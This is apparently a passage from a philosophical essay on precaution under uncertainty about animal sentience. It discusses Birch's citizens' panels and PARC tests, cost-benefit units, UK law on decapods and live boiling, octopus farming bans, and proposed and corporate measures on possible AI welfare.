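Boyer-Kassem distinguishes a decision rule, which people use to select a particular policy, from a "meta-principle", which places general conditions on how they select policies. Steel has proposed one such principle, the *meta-precautionary principle*, under which people should never let scientific uncertainty paralyse policymaking.

Suppose a ministry promises to act as soon as scientists prove that crabs feel pain. The ministry violates the principle, because that proof may never come. It would comply if it instead set a standard of evidence and a date for its decision, even if it then decided to do nothing.

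Klein thinks the precautionary principle is best understood in this way, and that laws based on it under Birch's 2017 proposals will therefore probably be less fine-grained than we would like. For example, a ministry may know that doubt about crab pain is no excuse for delay, but not whether to exempt small restaurants from a stunning rule. Klein suggests filling this gap with a parallel from the ethics of studying looted artefacts. The gap doesn't seem to trouble Birch, who wrote in 2017 that his framework was "not intended to settle these debates, only to start them".

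EU law has a similar structure. According to *The precautionary principle under EU law*, decision-makers should take the principle into account but remain free to decide whether to adopt a precautionary measure.

The meta-precautionary principle forbids a government to delay a decision until people agree on the right probabilities and values, because those arguments may never end. This adds a constraint to expected value maximisation, even though multiplying harms by probabilities never requires certainty. But the principle doesn't determine what the government should decide, so a prompt decision made at random would also satisfy it.

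### Who should judge proportionality?

Birch wants a better procedure than a coin toss. Under his Framework Principle 3, people should assess proportionality through informed, inclusive and democratic processes, and reconsider their decisions regularly and whenever significant new evidence emerges. An informed process uses the latest science, and an inclusive one represents every interest at stake. For example, a decision about crabs would involve both the shellfish industry and experts on animal welfare.

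Birch wants to involve the public mainly because of a danger he calls the "tyranny of expert values", in which advisers' own values determine a policy without proper democratic scrutiny. One of his examples is the advice to close schools during the pandemic. Another is the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's call for a moratorium on AI research that knowingly risks creating artificial sentience. The moratorium might prevent terrible suffering, but it might also deprive people of enormous economic gains. A computer scientist may be able to estimate both risks, but can't use computer science to decide how much economic growth people should give up to protect a machine that might suffer.

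Birch doesn't want ethicists to make these trade-offs either. They can explain how values conflict and suggest consistent ways to resolve the conflict, but he doesn't think they have special knowledge of how much each value should count. Some moral philosophers will think this understates their expertise, but even if it does, knowing the correct answer wouldn't by itself give them the authority to impose it.

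Elected politicians do have that authority, and Birch would let them implement, amend or overturn whatever the public recommends. But he thinks they are badly placed to work out what is proportionate. Such questions rarely decide elections, and parties have a strong incentive to put voters ahead of beings that can't vote. A referendum would give a clear mandate, but a country can't hold a well-informed one every time a new study of sentience appears. Birch therefore recommends citizens' panels, in which randomly selected members of the public hear evidence, deliberate and vote.

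### Could a common currency replace the panel?

Panels might be unnecessary if analysts could measure every cost and benefit in the right unit. One candidate unit is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, which resembles the quality-adjusted life years that health services use to compare treatments. Thoma's *Weighing the Costs and Benefits of Public Policy* (2021) discusses a version defended by Paul Dolan. Analysts add up the years of life that a policy gains or loses, weighting each year by how good people report their experiences to be. They can also give extra weight to gains for the worst off. The proportionate precaution would then be the one that maximises expected WELLBYs.

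Thoma objects that choosing this unit settles moral questions on which reasonable people disagree. If only experiences count, a lockdown that wrecks someone's plans does no harm unless it makes their experiences worse, and freedom and the natural environment matter only through their effects on how people feel.

Even people who agree that only experiences matter can disagree about how to distribute risks. In an example from Thoma, a government must choose between two policies for a population of ten million:

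- *Spread*: everyone faces an extra 0.002% risk of losing 30 WELLBYs.
- *Concentrated*: one thousand people face an extra 10% risk of losing 30 WELLBYs.

The expected loss is 10,000,000 × 0.00002 × 30 = 6,000 WELLBYs if the government spreads the risk, and 1,000 × 0.1 × 30 = 3,000 WELLBYs if it concentrates the risk. Someone who only adds up expected losses will concentrate it. Thoma sees an intuitive case for spreading it, because then nobody has to face a large danger to make others safer. A government would face a similar question if it could pay for crab welfare either by charging every diner a few pence or by risking the ruin of one fishing town.

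Thoma worries that if social scientists present a recommendation based on a single unit, without explaining the moral choices behind it, officials will find it hard to disagree with what looks like science. She would rather have several measures inform public deliberation and have elected officials openly resolve conflicts between values. An essay in the New Statesman (2022) similarly proposes tracking several indicators and having a political debate when they don't clearly favour one policy.

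Birch endorses Thoma's argument and adds a problem specific to animals. Analysts measure human WELLBYs mostly with questionnaires, which crabs can't fill in. Analysts would also need an exchange rate between species. Birch asks whether a dog's WELLBY is worth one human WELLBY or seven, and whether it matters how fast time seems to pass for the animal. People could invent many rules for these comparisons, but he thinks we have too little reason to prefer any of them.

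These arguments are strongest against the more ambitious version of step 5, which requires cost-benefit analysis. Calculating expected value doesn't require WELLBYs. I could weigh freedom, fairness and crab pain on my own scale, and if I gave enough weight to avoiding concentrated risks, spreading the risk might have the higher expected value. Thoma and Birch would object only if I used my scale to decide for everyone else.

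A defender of WELLBYs could let the public choose the scale. Dolan, for example, suggests studying which trade-offs people favour and using the results to decide how much extra weight the worst off should get. Thoma thinks this is a step in the right direction, but she thinks the public would need a say in every contentious assumption, including what the government should try to distribute fairly.

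### How a panel would work

Birch's procedure starts with a shortlist, drawn up before the panel meets, of options that policymakers and their scientific advisers consider feasible. This gives the advisers a lot of power, as Birch illustrates with Climate Assembly UK, where experts chose the proposals. As far as he can tell, members never considered the Green Party's plan, which included a carbon tax of £500 a tonne and a universal basic income. He proposes publishing the shortlist well in advance and letting interested groups force the panel to consider further feasible options.

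The panel would have at least 150 members (the philosopher Alexander Guerrero has suggested 450), selected at random so that they resemble the wider population. They would hear evidence together, split into groups of 10 to 25 to deliberate, and come back together to vote. They could also appoint extra members to speak for those a proposal would affect unusually severely, including animals.

Members would then apply the four PARC tests in order and set aside any option that failed one:

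| Test | What experts estimate | What citizens judge |
|---|---|---|
| Permissibility in principle | Which rights an option would suspend, and what other harms it would probably cause | Whether it departs too far from shared values to consider further |
| Adequacy | How much each option would reduce the risk | What level of risk is acceptable |
| Reasonable necessity | What each adequate option would cost, and whom it would harm | Whether they can justify those costs to the people who bear them |
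| Consistency | How people manage similar risks, and what new risks an option would create | Whether to accept an inconsistency, change past practice or think again |

The first test rules out any precaution that violates an absolute human right, such as the right not to be tortured. Panel members can also reject a lawful option as deeply unethical. Birch imagines a panel doing this with compulsory vaccination.

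An option is adequate if it reduces the risk to an acceptable level. If no permissible option can do that, the adequate option is the permissible one that reduces the risk the most.

The test of reasonable necessity is meant to stop people from adding measures to a package that already does enough. In 2018 the European Union banned three neonicotinoid pesticides credibly linked to the collapse of bee colonies. Banning all synthetic pesticides would have reduced the danger to bees further, but policymakers thought it excessive for that threat. Birch doesn't say whether they were right, and thinks a citizens' panel might have gone further.

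Consistency is broader here than in Steel's version. The panel also considers whether the evidence justifies treating some animals better than others, and whether current policies work against each other. In the summer of 2020, for example, the UK government encouraged people to eat in restaurants while preparing for a second wave of COVID-19.

Birch would let experts present any available cost-benefit analyses when the panel discusses adequacy and reasonable necessity. Panel members could use the results as evidence and question the assumptions behind them, but the results wouldn't settle conflicts between values. Birch describes his proposal as "a procedure, not a decision rule", so nobody can tell in advance what a panel will recommend.

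The division of labour isn't complete, because experts can influence a vote through the words they use for probabilities. On a scale that UK officials often use, an outcome has to be about 40% likely to count as a "realistic possibility", and a 5% likelihood is a "remote chance". If snails had a 5% chance of being sentient, this scale would make that chance sound unimportant, although Birch could still regard their sentience as a realistic possibility and classify them as sentience candidates. He thinks the official scale is flawed and suggests using a better one, but someone has to decide where its boundaries go. He accepts that experts will make some value judgements of this kind, and wants members to be able to question those judgements.

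### A reply to both halves of the dilemma

Birch's procedure avoids paralysis because a credible risk to a sentience candidate leads only to a discussion. The panel can consider a risk to crabs and a risk to cancer patients without facing contradictory requirements, because neither risk forbids anything by itself. Birch's framework also includes Steel's meta-precautionary principle, which rules out postponing a difficult case forever.

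The procedure also seems to escape step 6, because it gives no verdict until people carry it out, and two panels could both follow it and reach different verdicts on the same evidence. In the snail case, expected value favours the present farming method. One panel might consider a 5% risk of severe suffering unacceptable and require the gentler method, while another might accept the risk and let the present method continue.

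A procedure differs from an expected-value calculation, but only in the way that a parliament does. The critic wanted to know whether precaution gives us a reason to choose the gentler method when expected value favours the present one, and describing who should make the choice doesn't provide such a reason.

### Has the weighing only changed hands?

Birch acknowledges that panel members will "use their own values to do the weighing". He thinks their judgement has more authority than an adviser's because a representative panel will ideally reach the decision the whole society would have reached with good information and time to deliberate.

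The PARC tests can still lead to a different result from expected value, even if everyone agrees on the numbers. Suppose a farming method might cause suffering with a badness of 100, and the panel is considering three possible rules:

| Rule | Chance of suffering | Expected suffering | Cost of the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10% | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Medium | 4% | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Strict | 1% | 1 | 30 | 31 |

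The light rule has the lowest total, so it has the highest expected value. But suppose the panel decides that any risk above 5% is unacceptable. The light rule then fails the adequacy test. The strict rule fails the test of reasonable necessity, because the medium rule is adequate and costs much less. If the medium rule is also consistent with other policies, the panel recommends it.

Now suppose the medium rule costs 900 and the strict one 3,000. The medium rule is still the cheapest adequate option, so a panel that stuck to its 5% limit would seem to have to recommend it. A sensible panel would surely find a way out. Members could say that 10% is an acceptable risk after all, or that a cost of 900 isn't *reasonably* necessary. (If the cost created a serious new danger to people, they could also appeal to consistency.)

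Birch says that when we think about precautions, we need to ask whether the cure is worse than the disease. None of the four tests covers exactly this question, so members have to answer it while deciding what is "acceptable" or "reasonable". If they relax their limit whenever a rule's costs are too high for the risk it removes, they are comparing costs with risks, as predicted in step 4 of the dilemma. They may not be using expected value, but the procedure doesn't specify an alternative.

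The problem is clearest for an individual panel member. She has listened to the experts and the other citizens, and now she has to vote on whether a 5% risk is acceptable. She can't settle this by asking what the panel thinks, because the panel hasn't decided yet. If she believes that expected value is the only defensible way to compare risks with costs, she can use it to decide what counts as acceptable. If she thinks we should be more cautious than that, she needs a reason, which brings us back to the arguments about risk aversion and recklessness.

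Birch could reply that she doesn't need a theory, since ordinary people constantly judge which risks are worth taking. He could also say that a decision can be legitimate even if some of the reasoning behind it is mistaken, just as a candidate can legitimately win an election because voters misunderstood her policies. Both replies seem right, but they don't refute step 5, because a critic can accept that the panel has the right to decide and still think it decided badly.

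Żuradzki asks for a fuller explanation of how Birch's framework leads to different recommendations in different cases. One possible answer is that different panels will make different judgements. This would explain the difference, but a snail farmer who has to change methods while a neighbouring prawn farmer doesn't will also want to know what justifies it. The consistency test at least requires the panel to look for a justification.

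### When several options pass, or none

If at least one option is permissible, some option will always pass the adequacy test, because the best available risk reduction counts as adequate when nothing better is possible. But that option may fail a later test. For example, closing the schools might fail if it put children at grave risk. If every option fails at least one test, the panel has to decide which failure matters least.

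Several options may also pass. One way of protecting crabs might raise prices for everyone, while another might put forty people out of work, and members might think either burden was reasonably necessary. Birch's procedure ends with a discussion and a vote on the final recommendations, so the panel can still choose between them.

Voting on one test at a time, however, can lead a panel to approve a rule as proportionate when every member thinks it is disproportionate. Suppose a panel of 160 divides into four groups of 40, and each group thinks a proposed stunning rule fails a different test. The rule then passes each test by 120 votes to 40, so it counts as proportionate. Philosophers call this type of problem the discursive dilemma. Real panels will rarely divide so evenly, and members could reject the rule in the final vote. But they would then be overruling the results of the tests that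 were supposed to structure their decision.

### Who speaks for the crabs?

One of Birch's reasons for not leaving these questions to politicians is that politicians neglect beings that can't vote, but animals such as crabs can't sit on citizens' panels either. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong expect panels to protect established human interests, which fits badly with a framework meant to err on the side of protecting sentience candidates. They imagine a philosopher who accepts all Birch's principles, concludes that human-centred panels would violate them, and recommends something much more radical.

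Birch's answer is to let panels co-opt people to represent animals. Suppose a panel of 150 splits into ten groups and adds one such representative to each. A majority of the 160 voters is now 81. If all ten representatives vote for protection, it needs 71 more votes, compared with the 76 it would have needed without them. The representatives would therefore have to rely mainly on persuasion, but they would be present in every group's discussion.

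A panel could also refuse to co-opt anyone. Birch accepts this because he thinks the public is more likely to have confidence in the result if the panel expands by choice. Panels may still treat crabs better than parliaments do, since their members don't have to win re-election and would spend several days on the question. That doesn't answer Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, who think fair representation of animals might lead to very different conclusions about what is proportionate.

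They also doubt that ordinary citizens could learn enough about such a technical subject. Birch tries to deal with this by having experts decide which animals are sentience candidates, and citizens decide only what to do about them. He adds that ordinary people know a great deal about suffering from their own lives, and quotes W. E. B. Du Bois's line that "only the sufferer knows his sufferings". But that line is also a reason to doubt that anyone on the panel knows what boiling is like for a crab. Birch replies that a panel of experts wouldn't know either.

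The objection that panels take a lot of work is harder to dismiss. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that each policy and each type of animal would need its own panel, which would have to meet again whenever important evidence appeared. Birch suggests less demanding versions. Universities could run their own panels, and the boards that review animal research could use the PARC tests to give their lay members a clearer role. A chef could ask himself whether he could justify his kitchen's rules to an imaginary panel, though Birch calls this a "poor substitute" for a real one. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong admit that the obvious alternatives to panels are unappealing too.

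The philosopher Cristina Lafont worries instead about the people who aren't on the panel. Suppose its members hear the arguments, become convinced that the law should make everyone vegan, and recommend this to a public that hasn't heard those arguments. Lafont thinks it would be undemocratic to expect everyone else to defer to a decision whose reasons they neither understand nor accept.

Birch agrees that nobody should defer to a panel about compulsory veganism, because that policy is so far from anything people currently agree on. His panels would take it as agreed that we should take proportionate steps to protect sentience candidates, and would consider only which steps are proportionate. If a panel's recommendation contradicted a central policy of the elected government, he would consider a referendum. This is a reasonable answer to Lafont, but it makes the complaint about human bias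 harder to answer. Even if a panel decided that animals deserved much more protection than they get, its recommendations would carry the least authority when they involved the most change.

### Does seeking agreement lower the standard?

Adenitire warns that seeking consensus may produce a minimal standard of protection, and that Birch may lower the standard further by including serious academic views on which animals have no moral status. If a principle has to be acceptable to people who think that cruelty to a crab wrongs only other people, or only the person who is cruel, it can't include much about what we owe the crab.

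This objection applies more to Birch's framework principles than to his panels. The principles need wide agreement, but a panel can decide by majority vote, so a few members who think crabs don't matter couldn't veto a rule requiring crabs to be stunned. The principles also describe what people should do "at minimum", which leaves everyone free to do more.

However, the first PARC test treats humans and animals very differently. A precaution that violates an absolute human right is ruled out immediately, no matter how much animal suffering it would prevent. There is no matching rule against leaving animals to suffer, so a panel could decide that boiling crabs alive is an acceptable risk. A rights-based approach could protect animals from some kinds of treatment, whatever the panel decided. Adenitire says such an approach would be more robust but less likely to be adopted.

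Crabs may gain more from a modest rule that governments enforce than from a right that governments ignore. Supporters of a rights-based approach would also have to decide which animals of uncertain sentience have rights. If every sentience candidate had robust rights, we would again face the problem of mosquitoes and malaria nets. But someone who shares Birch's doubts about such rights for insects could still think that crabs or pigs should have them.

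Birch doesn't seem to have replied to Adenitire directly. At the start of December 2026, the journal *Animal Sentience* listed 21 commentaries on Birch's précis of his book, but no response from him.

### What real panels have done

If panels always agreed with cost-benefit analyses, they would reach the same conclusions at greater expense. Birch offers some evidence that they can at least disagree with experts. In 2021 and 2022 he answered questions from members of the public in dialogues that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics had organised about genome editing. He had worried beforehand about "expertise laundering", in which experts give a panel their opinions and the panel returns them as the will of the people.

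Instead, he found that members deferred to the experts about science but disagreed with them on many questions of value. They noticed that companies could use attractive examples, such as making animals resistant to disease, to defend a trend towards more intensive farming that ought to be reversed. Soon afterwards, the Council published an expert report that repeatedly described intensive methods as "entrenched" and treated this as a reason to consider editing animals to suit their conditions. Birch thinks the public was better placed to judge what society could change.

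This is one participant's account, and Birch already favoured some of the conclusions he praises. It also compares citizens with a group of bioethics experts, not with a cost-benefit analysis.

Climate Assembly UK provides even less evidence about trade-offs. Ninety-nine per cent of its members supported "forests and better forest management", but they didn't have to choose between specific policies. In the 2019 general election, the Conservatives promised to plant 30 million trees a year and Labour 100 million. We can't tell from the members' vote which promise they preferred, or what they would have given up to pay for it.

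A better test would be to give the same options and evidence to a citizens' panel and a team of economists, and compare their rankings. A difference would still be hard to interpret, because the citizens might care about something the economists left out, or they might be neglecting probabilities in the way Sunstein describes. Agreement would be ambiguous too, since the citizens might have trusted the economists' figures.

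The Nuffield dialogues suggest one possible difference between precaution and cost-benefit analysis. According to Birch, the members saw that the real issue was what sort of relationship people want with the animals in their care. A standard cost-benefit analysis would count that only to the extent that people were willing to pay for it.

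## What has bounded precaution forbidden or permitted in practice?

Ministers and officials have made the UK's decisions about crabs without waiting for a citizens' panel. So far they have forbidden very little, whereas we would expect strong precaution to have led them to forbid far too much. An assessment of costs came only years after the main decision. If precaution were really cost-benefit analysis, we would expect a calculation behind each decision.

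### Into the long grass

Before 2021, doubts about the evidence helped keep decapods out of animal welfare law. In 2005 a panel of the European Food Safety Authority recommended protecting them, saying the evidence "clearly indicates" that they feel pain. Birch thinks the panel overstated its case. The UK bioscience sector replied in 2009 that "extensive studies" had found no such evidence. Birch calls this doubly misleading, because there had been few studies and the latest ones had found some evidence of pain. The EU's 2010 directive on animal research then protected cephalopods but not decapods.

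By 2017 neither the EU nor the UK had responded to the hermit crab experiments. Birch complained that officials were using the weakness of the evidence to "kick the issue of decapod welfare into the long grass". Evidence of sentience is always tentative, so officials could use this excuse to delay indefinitely.

This history counts against the criticism that weak precaution is trivial. Even if no reasonable official demands complete certainty, officials can delay just as long by repeatedly asking for slightly better evidence.

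### What the 2022 Act requires

The government commissioned the 2021 review from the London School of Economics (LSE), and Birch led it. According to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021), the government confirmed on the day the review was published that its sentience bill would cover all decapods and cephalopods. The House of Lords amended the bill about two weeks later.

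This is close to how BAR and ACT are meant to work, since ministers used the evidence to decide which animals the law covers and left the question of what to do for them until later. But it isn't independent support for Birch's approach, because he led the review they relied on.

Under the UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, the government must maintain an Animal Sentience Committee, which may report on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm animals as sentient beings. The minister must respond to Parliament within three months, not counting recesses. In February 2025, for example, the committee reported on how well the authorities enforce animal welfare law, and the government replied in June (Defra's *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2025)).

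Ministers don't have to follow the committee's advice. Defra's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) state that animal welfare need not take precedence over other considerations. If the committee reported that a fishing policy harms a billion prawns, a minister could reply that jobs matter more and still comply with the Act. The Act doesn't make it an offence to boil a crab, sell one alive or farm an octopus.

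So the Act works as a procedure. It resembles Birch's duty to consider precautions but is weaker, because ministers have to respond only when the committee chooses to report on a policy. Defra's notes list the evidence review among the related documents, but no estimate of costs. The Act's main direct cost is running a committee, so there was little to estimate, and almost any probability of crab suffering would justify that cost. Expected-value reasoning and bounded precaution would therefore both have supported the Act.

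The Act's coverage doesn't follow the evidence exactly. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) classifies adult insects as sentience candidates, along with the suborder of decapods that includes crabs and lobsters. He makes the other suborder, which includes most farmed prawns, a priority for further research. Yet the Act covers all decapods and no insects, although ministers can add other invertebrates if both Houses of Parliament agree. So on Birch's classification, the Act covers these prawns on weaker evidence than there is for the insects it excludes. One simple explanation is that the government had asked LSE about decapods and cephalopods, not insects.

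Politics also shaped the Act, which fulfilled a promise in the Conservative Party's 2019 manifesto. The committee's recommendations must respect "religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage", a phrase that also appears in the EU treaty article on animal sentience. Neither the strength of the evidence nor a calculation of animal welfare explains this limit. A parliament can pass such a law for many reasons, so the Act's passage doesn't show that the principle behind it is coherent.

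The Act doesn't refute Sunstein either. He expects people who follow strong precaution to reach decisions anyway, by overlooking some of the risks. The Act avoids paralysis because it forbids nothing, so we can learn little from it about rules that do forbid something.

### Is it already illegal to boil a crab alive?

The LSE review went much further than the Act. According to Snopes' *Boiling Lobsters Alive May Eventually Be Illegal in the UK* (2021), it recommended bans on boiling unstunned animals, slowly heating them in water, pulling them apart and putting them in fresh water. It considered the most reasonable slaughter methods to be spiking crabs in two places, splitting lobsters lengthways, and electrocution with a specialist device.

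Four years later, the government promised guidance on live boiling. In March 2026 the minister told Parliament that the guidance was still "under development" (Eagle 2026, *Cephalopods and Shellfish*).

People disagree about whether live boiling is legal in the meantime. The trade magazine The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans* reported that a prohibition would need further legislation. The Animal Law Foundation and its co-signatories think it is already an offence, and in 2026 they wrote to the Welsh Government to say so. As the UK Human Rights Blog summarises it, their argument goes like this:

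1. The Welsh rules on killing animals, which date from 2014, forbid causing decapods avoidable pain, distress or suffering.
2. Parliament has recognised that decapods are sentient.
3. A competent person can split a lobster in ten seconds or less, but boiling one alive can take several minutes.
4. So live boiling causes avoidable suffering, and the rules already forbid it.

England has similar rules. Defra has promised to clarify that live boiling is unacceptable under "existing" requirements, so it must think those requirements already rule it out. The campaigners therefore seem to be right about the government's view, though a court could still interpret the requirements differently.

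If they are right about the law too, recognising sentience mattered more than the text of the 2022 Act suggests. The duty not to cause avoidable suffering already existed, but a cook could say that a crab doesn't suffer. Recognition makes that defence much harder. This fits the reading of precaution as a duty of care, in which a weak precautionary principle stops doubts about sentience from cancelling the duty.

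### How much does "avoidable" allow?

We could avoid all suffering at slaughter by not slaughtering animals, but the rules on killing don't require that. Under these rules, people will still kill crabs for food, and the question is whether there is a less painful way to do it. This is like Birch's 2017 reading of "cost-effective", on which the goal is fixed and costs matter only in choosing between means.

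But it's unclear whether suffering counts as "avoidable" if the only humane method is very expensive. One clue is that Defra wants to stop slaughterhouses stunning pigs with carbon dioxide because the gas causes avoidable suffering and there are "commercially feasible alternatives". Hardly anyone doubts that pigs are sentient, so this isn't precaution about sentience. If Defra treats crabs the same way once the law covers them, precaution is only the reason they are covered.

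A feasibility test also differs from a cost-benefit test. An industry might be able to afford a method whose cost exceeds its expected benefit, or be unable to afford one whose expected benefit exceeds its cost.

The best evidence about costs comes from the Shellfish Association of Great Britain's *Crustacean Welfare* (2026). All the major UK processors already use electrical stunning equipment, and the main supermarkets haven't sold live crustaceans for years. The guidance will therefore mostly affect fishmongers, restaurants and caterers. Defra assessed the financial impact at the association's insistence, in what the association calls a "de minimis manner". The association hadn't seen the result as of January 2026.

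The association, which has an interest in the outcome, also complains that Defra set the main aims of the guidance before developing it. If so, the assessment didn't determine whether Defra would act against live boiling, though it might still affect the details.

On a rough calculation, expected value would probably support the rule anyway. Suppose a cook earns £15 an hour and takes ten seconds to split a lobster. That costs about 4p. If there is a 10% chance that lobsters are sentient, splitting is worth it as long as sparing a sentient lobster several minutes of boiling is worth more than about 42p. Training and equipment would add to the cost, but splitting would probably still be worth it. So we can't use this case to test whether precaution differs from expected value.

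Prawns would be a better test. Splitting a thousand of them at ten seconds each would take nearly three hours and cost more than £40, for a much smaller meal. The association expects the guidance to leave out prawns and shrimps. If Defra leaves them out because the evidence is weaker, it will be using something like an evidence bar, but if it does so because killing them individually takes too long, it will be deciding on cost.

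### What stayed legal

The government hasn't adopted all of the review's recommendations. According to Eurogroup for Animals' *Decapods and cephalopods to be recognised as sentient beings under UK law*, one was to ban the sale of live decapods to untrained people. When an MP asked about a broader ban on selling live decapods to the public as food, Eagle (2025) answered in *Shellfish* that there were no plans for one. The rules on killing require knowledge and skill, so if they apply at home, someone without them can buy a live lobster but can't legally kill it.

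Research on decapods also continues outside the UK's main law on animal experiments. The government's *Decapods* call for evidence explains that this law covers only vertebrates and cephalopods. Klein's imagined cancer researchers therefore wouldn't need a licence under it to experiment on crabs. Recognising that crabs are sentient didn't commit the government to stopping research on them.

The government also has not decided whether to bring decapods under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, the main law against cruelty. Eagle (2026), in *Shellfish*, promised an "evidence-based and proportionate approach" and said the government would not decide while officials were still gathering evidence. This sounds like another indefinite delay, although the missing evidence is about how traders handle live crabs after capture, not about whether crabs feel pain. The minister expected one study to finish in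 2026 but gave no date for a decision. Birch's amended rules also allow research before a decision, but only if the research is urgent and lawmakers revisit the question soon.

Campaigners can speed up government action. *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (Restaurant Online, 2025) reports that the Animal Law Foundation had threatened legal action before the government made its promise on live boiling. It also cites a poll in which almost 80% of the British public called live boiling unacceptable if the animals experience pain. That condition removes the uncertainty that makes precaution controversial. A government could respond to the threat or the poll without a view on how to act when sentience is in doubt.

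### Octopus farming

Birch thinks it very unlikely that octopus farms can meet reasonable expectations about welfare and humane slaughter, and concludes that banning them would be proportionate. Whether a ban is proportionate depends mainly on whether anything milder would work. Banning crab meat would be excessive because cooks can kill crabs quickly. But octopuses are mostly solitary and may attack each other when crowded. If no farm can keep and kill them humanely, better regulation won't solve the problem, and a ban may be the mildest measure that does.

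He treats insect farming differently. Companies would need a licence, and to get one they would have to sign up to a code of good practice on welfare, paying for the research behind it if necessary. Octopuses and adult insects are both sentience candidates, so meeting the evidence bar can't explain why one kind of farm gets a ban and the other a licence. That depends on what a milder measure could achieve. (Birch offers both as proposals for a democratic process to consider, not as final verdicts.)

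Washington State banned octopus farming in March 2024, and California followed in September with a law that also bans the sale of farmed octopus. The sales ban addresses one of Sunstein's worries, that a ban on farming alone might only move the farms elsewhere.

These laws clearly forbid something without forbidding everything, since people can still catch and eat wild octopuses. But it is less clear that they are precautionary. California's legislators called octopuses sentient in the law's findings, rather than possibly sentient, which makes the ban look like ordinary protection for animals that can suffer. The UK's Act also refers to "animals as sentient beings", with no mention of doubt. The laws could still be precautionary, because legislators could have used a low evidence bar to decide which animals to call sentient and then left the uncertainty out of the text.

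It also helped that commercial octopus farming had barely begun, so legislators didn't have to close an established industry. Sunstein might see loss aversion here, because people notice the jobs that a ban destroys more than the jobs it prevents. An expected-value calculation should include both, along with any reduction in fishing for wild octopuses and the fish or other seafood that farmed octopuses would eat.

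Even so, expected value could easily support a ban. Suppose a farm would bring benefits worth 10 but cause suffering as bad as 100 if octopuses are sentient. A ban is then better if the probability of sentience is above 10%, and the evidence for octopuses is among the strongest for any invertebrate. Birch's reasoning fits bounded precaution because he starts by asking what would prevent the suffering, but an expected-value calculation may well give the same verdict.

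### Proposals for AI

In 2017 Birch declined to extend the ASPP to artificial intelligence, calling that "a different debate for another occasion". He has since proposed two measures for AI, which are more limited than Metzinger's moratorium:

| Proposal | When it applies | What it demands | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger's moratorium | Research aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it | Stop the research | It lasts until 2050 and covers only this research |
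| Birch's run-ahead principle | AI could credibly develop in ways that create risks of suffering | Regulate more strictly than current systems would justify | The future risks must be credible |
| Birch's licensing scheme | A company tries to create a sentience candidate, or its work creates even a small risk of doing so | Get a licence and follow a code of good practice | The demands are fairly mild |

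The moratorium is the closest of the three to strong precaution. It has limits, but none of them requires comparing the risk with what people would lose by stopping. How much it forbids depends on what counts as knowingly risking consciousness. If a one-in-a-million chance is enough, it could stop a great deal of AI research, including work that might help patients, as in Klein's example.

Birch thinks a moratorium might be appropriate for neural organoids, small clusters of living human brain cells, if researchers create a type that is a sentience candidate. An organoid with a working brainstem that produces cycles of sleep and waking would qualify. He wants any ban to target only that type and allow other organoid research to continue. A similar ban for AI would cover particular kinds of system, not everything that might conceivably be conscious.

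Under the run-ahead principle, measures should go beyond what today's technology would justify, taking account of where the technology might credibly go. This can also make sense on expected value, even though it sounds disproportionate. Suppose a regulatory scheme costs 2 units a year to run and would prevent 50 units of suffering a year if AI systems are sentient. If the probability of sentience is 1%, the expected benefit is only 0.5 units a year, so the scheme isn't worth running. At 10%, the expected benefit is 5 units, for a net value of 3 a year.

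Now suppose the scheme takes five years to set up and the probability will reach 10% in five years. If the government waits until then to start, it loses five years of protection, worth 15 units. If it starts now, the scheme will be ready on time. In this example, following the run-ahead principle just means planning ahead. The principle would differ from expected-value reasoning only if it required regulators to act on futures that were credible but too unlikely to justify the cost.

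The licensing scheme would apply to work with a "small risk" of creating a sentience candidate, which could cover every leading AI company. The companies could carry on working if they followed the code, which would include norms of transparency. This is a modest demand, but it would grow if the code became strict, so whether the scheme is proportionate depends on rules that nobody has written yet.

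### What an AI company has done

Anthropic has adopted some welfare measures without waiting for a law. In August 2025 it gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. The company wrote that it was highly uncertain whether its models had any moral status, but was looking for "low-cost interventions" in case their welfare mattered.

In November 2025 Anthropic also promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that training produces) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed. Model welfare was one of its reasons, along with safety and the interests of users and researchers. The company said it still had to retire older models because the cost of keeping models available rises with their number.

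This reasoning fits Ng's version of precaution better than Birch's, because Anthropic didn't first establish that its models were sentience candidates. If a measure's downsides amount to 1 unit and it might prevent suffering with a badness of 1,000, expected value supports it whenever the probability of preventing that suffering is above 0.1%. Besides the expense, letting a chatbot end a conversation might encourage users to believe it has feelings, the over-attribution that worries Kaczmarek. A company might also adopt such a measure partly for the publicity.

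Anthropic told the models not to end a conversation if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. This exception doesn't look like a cost-benefit calculation, because it puts the person's safety first without requiring a comparison between the danger to the user and the chance that the model is suffering. Someone maximising expected value might make the same exception, but would have to make that comparison.
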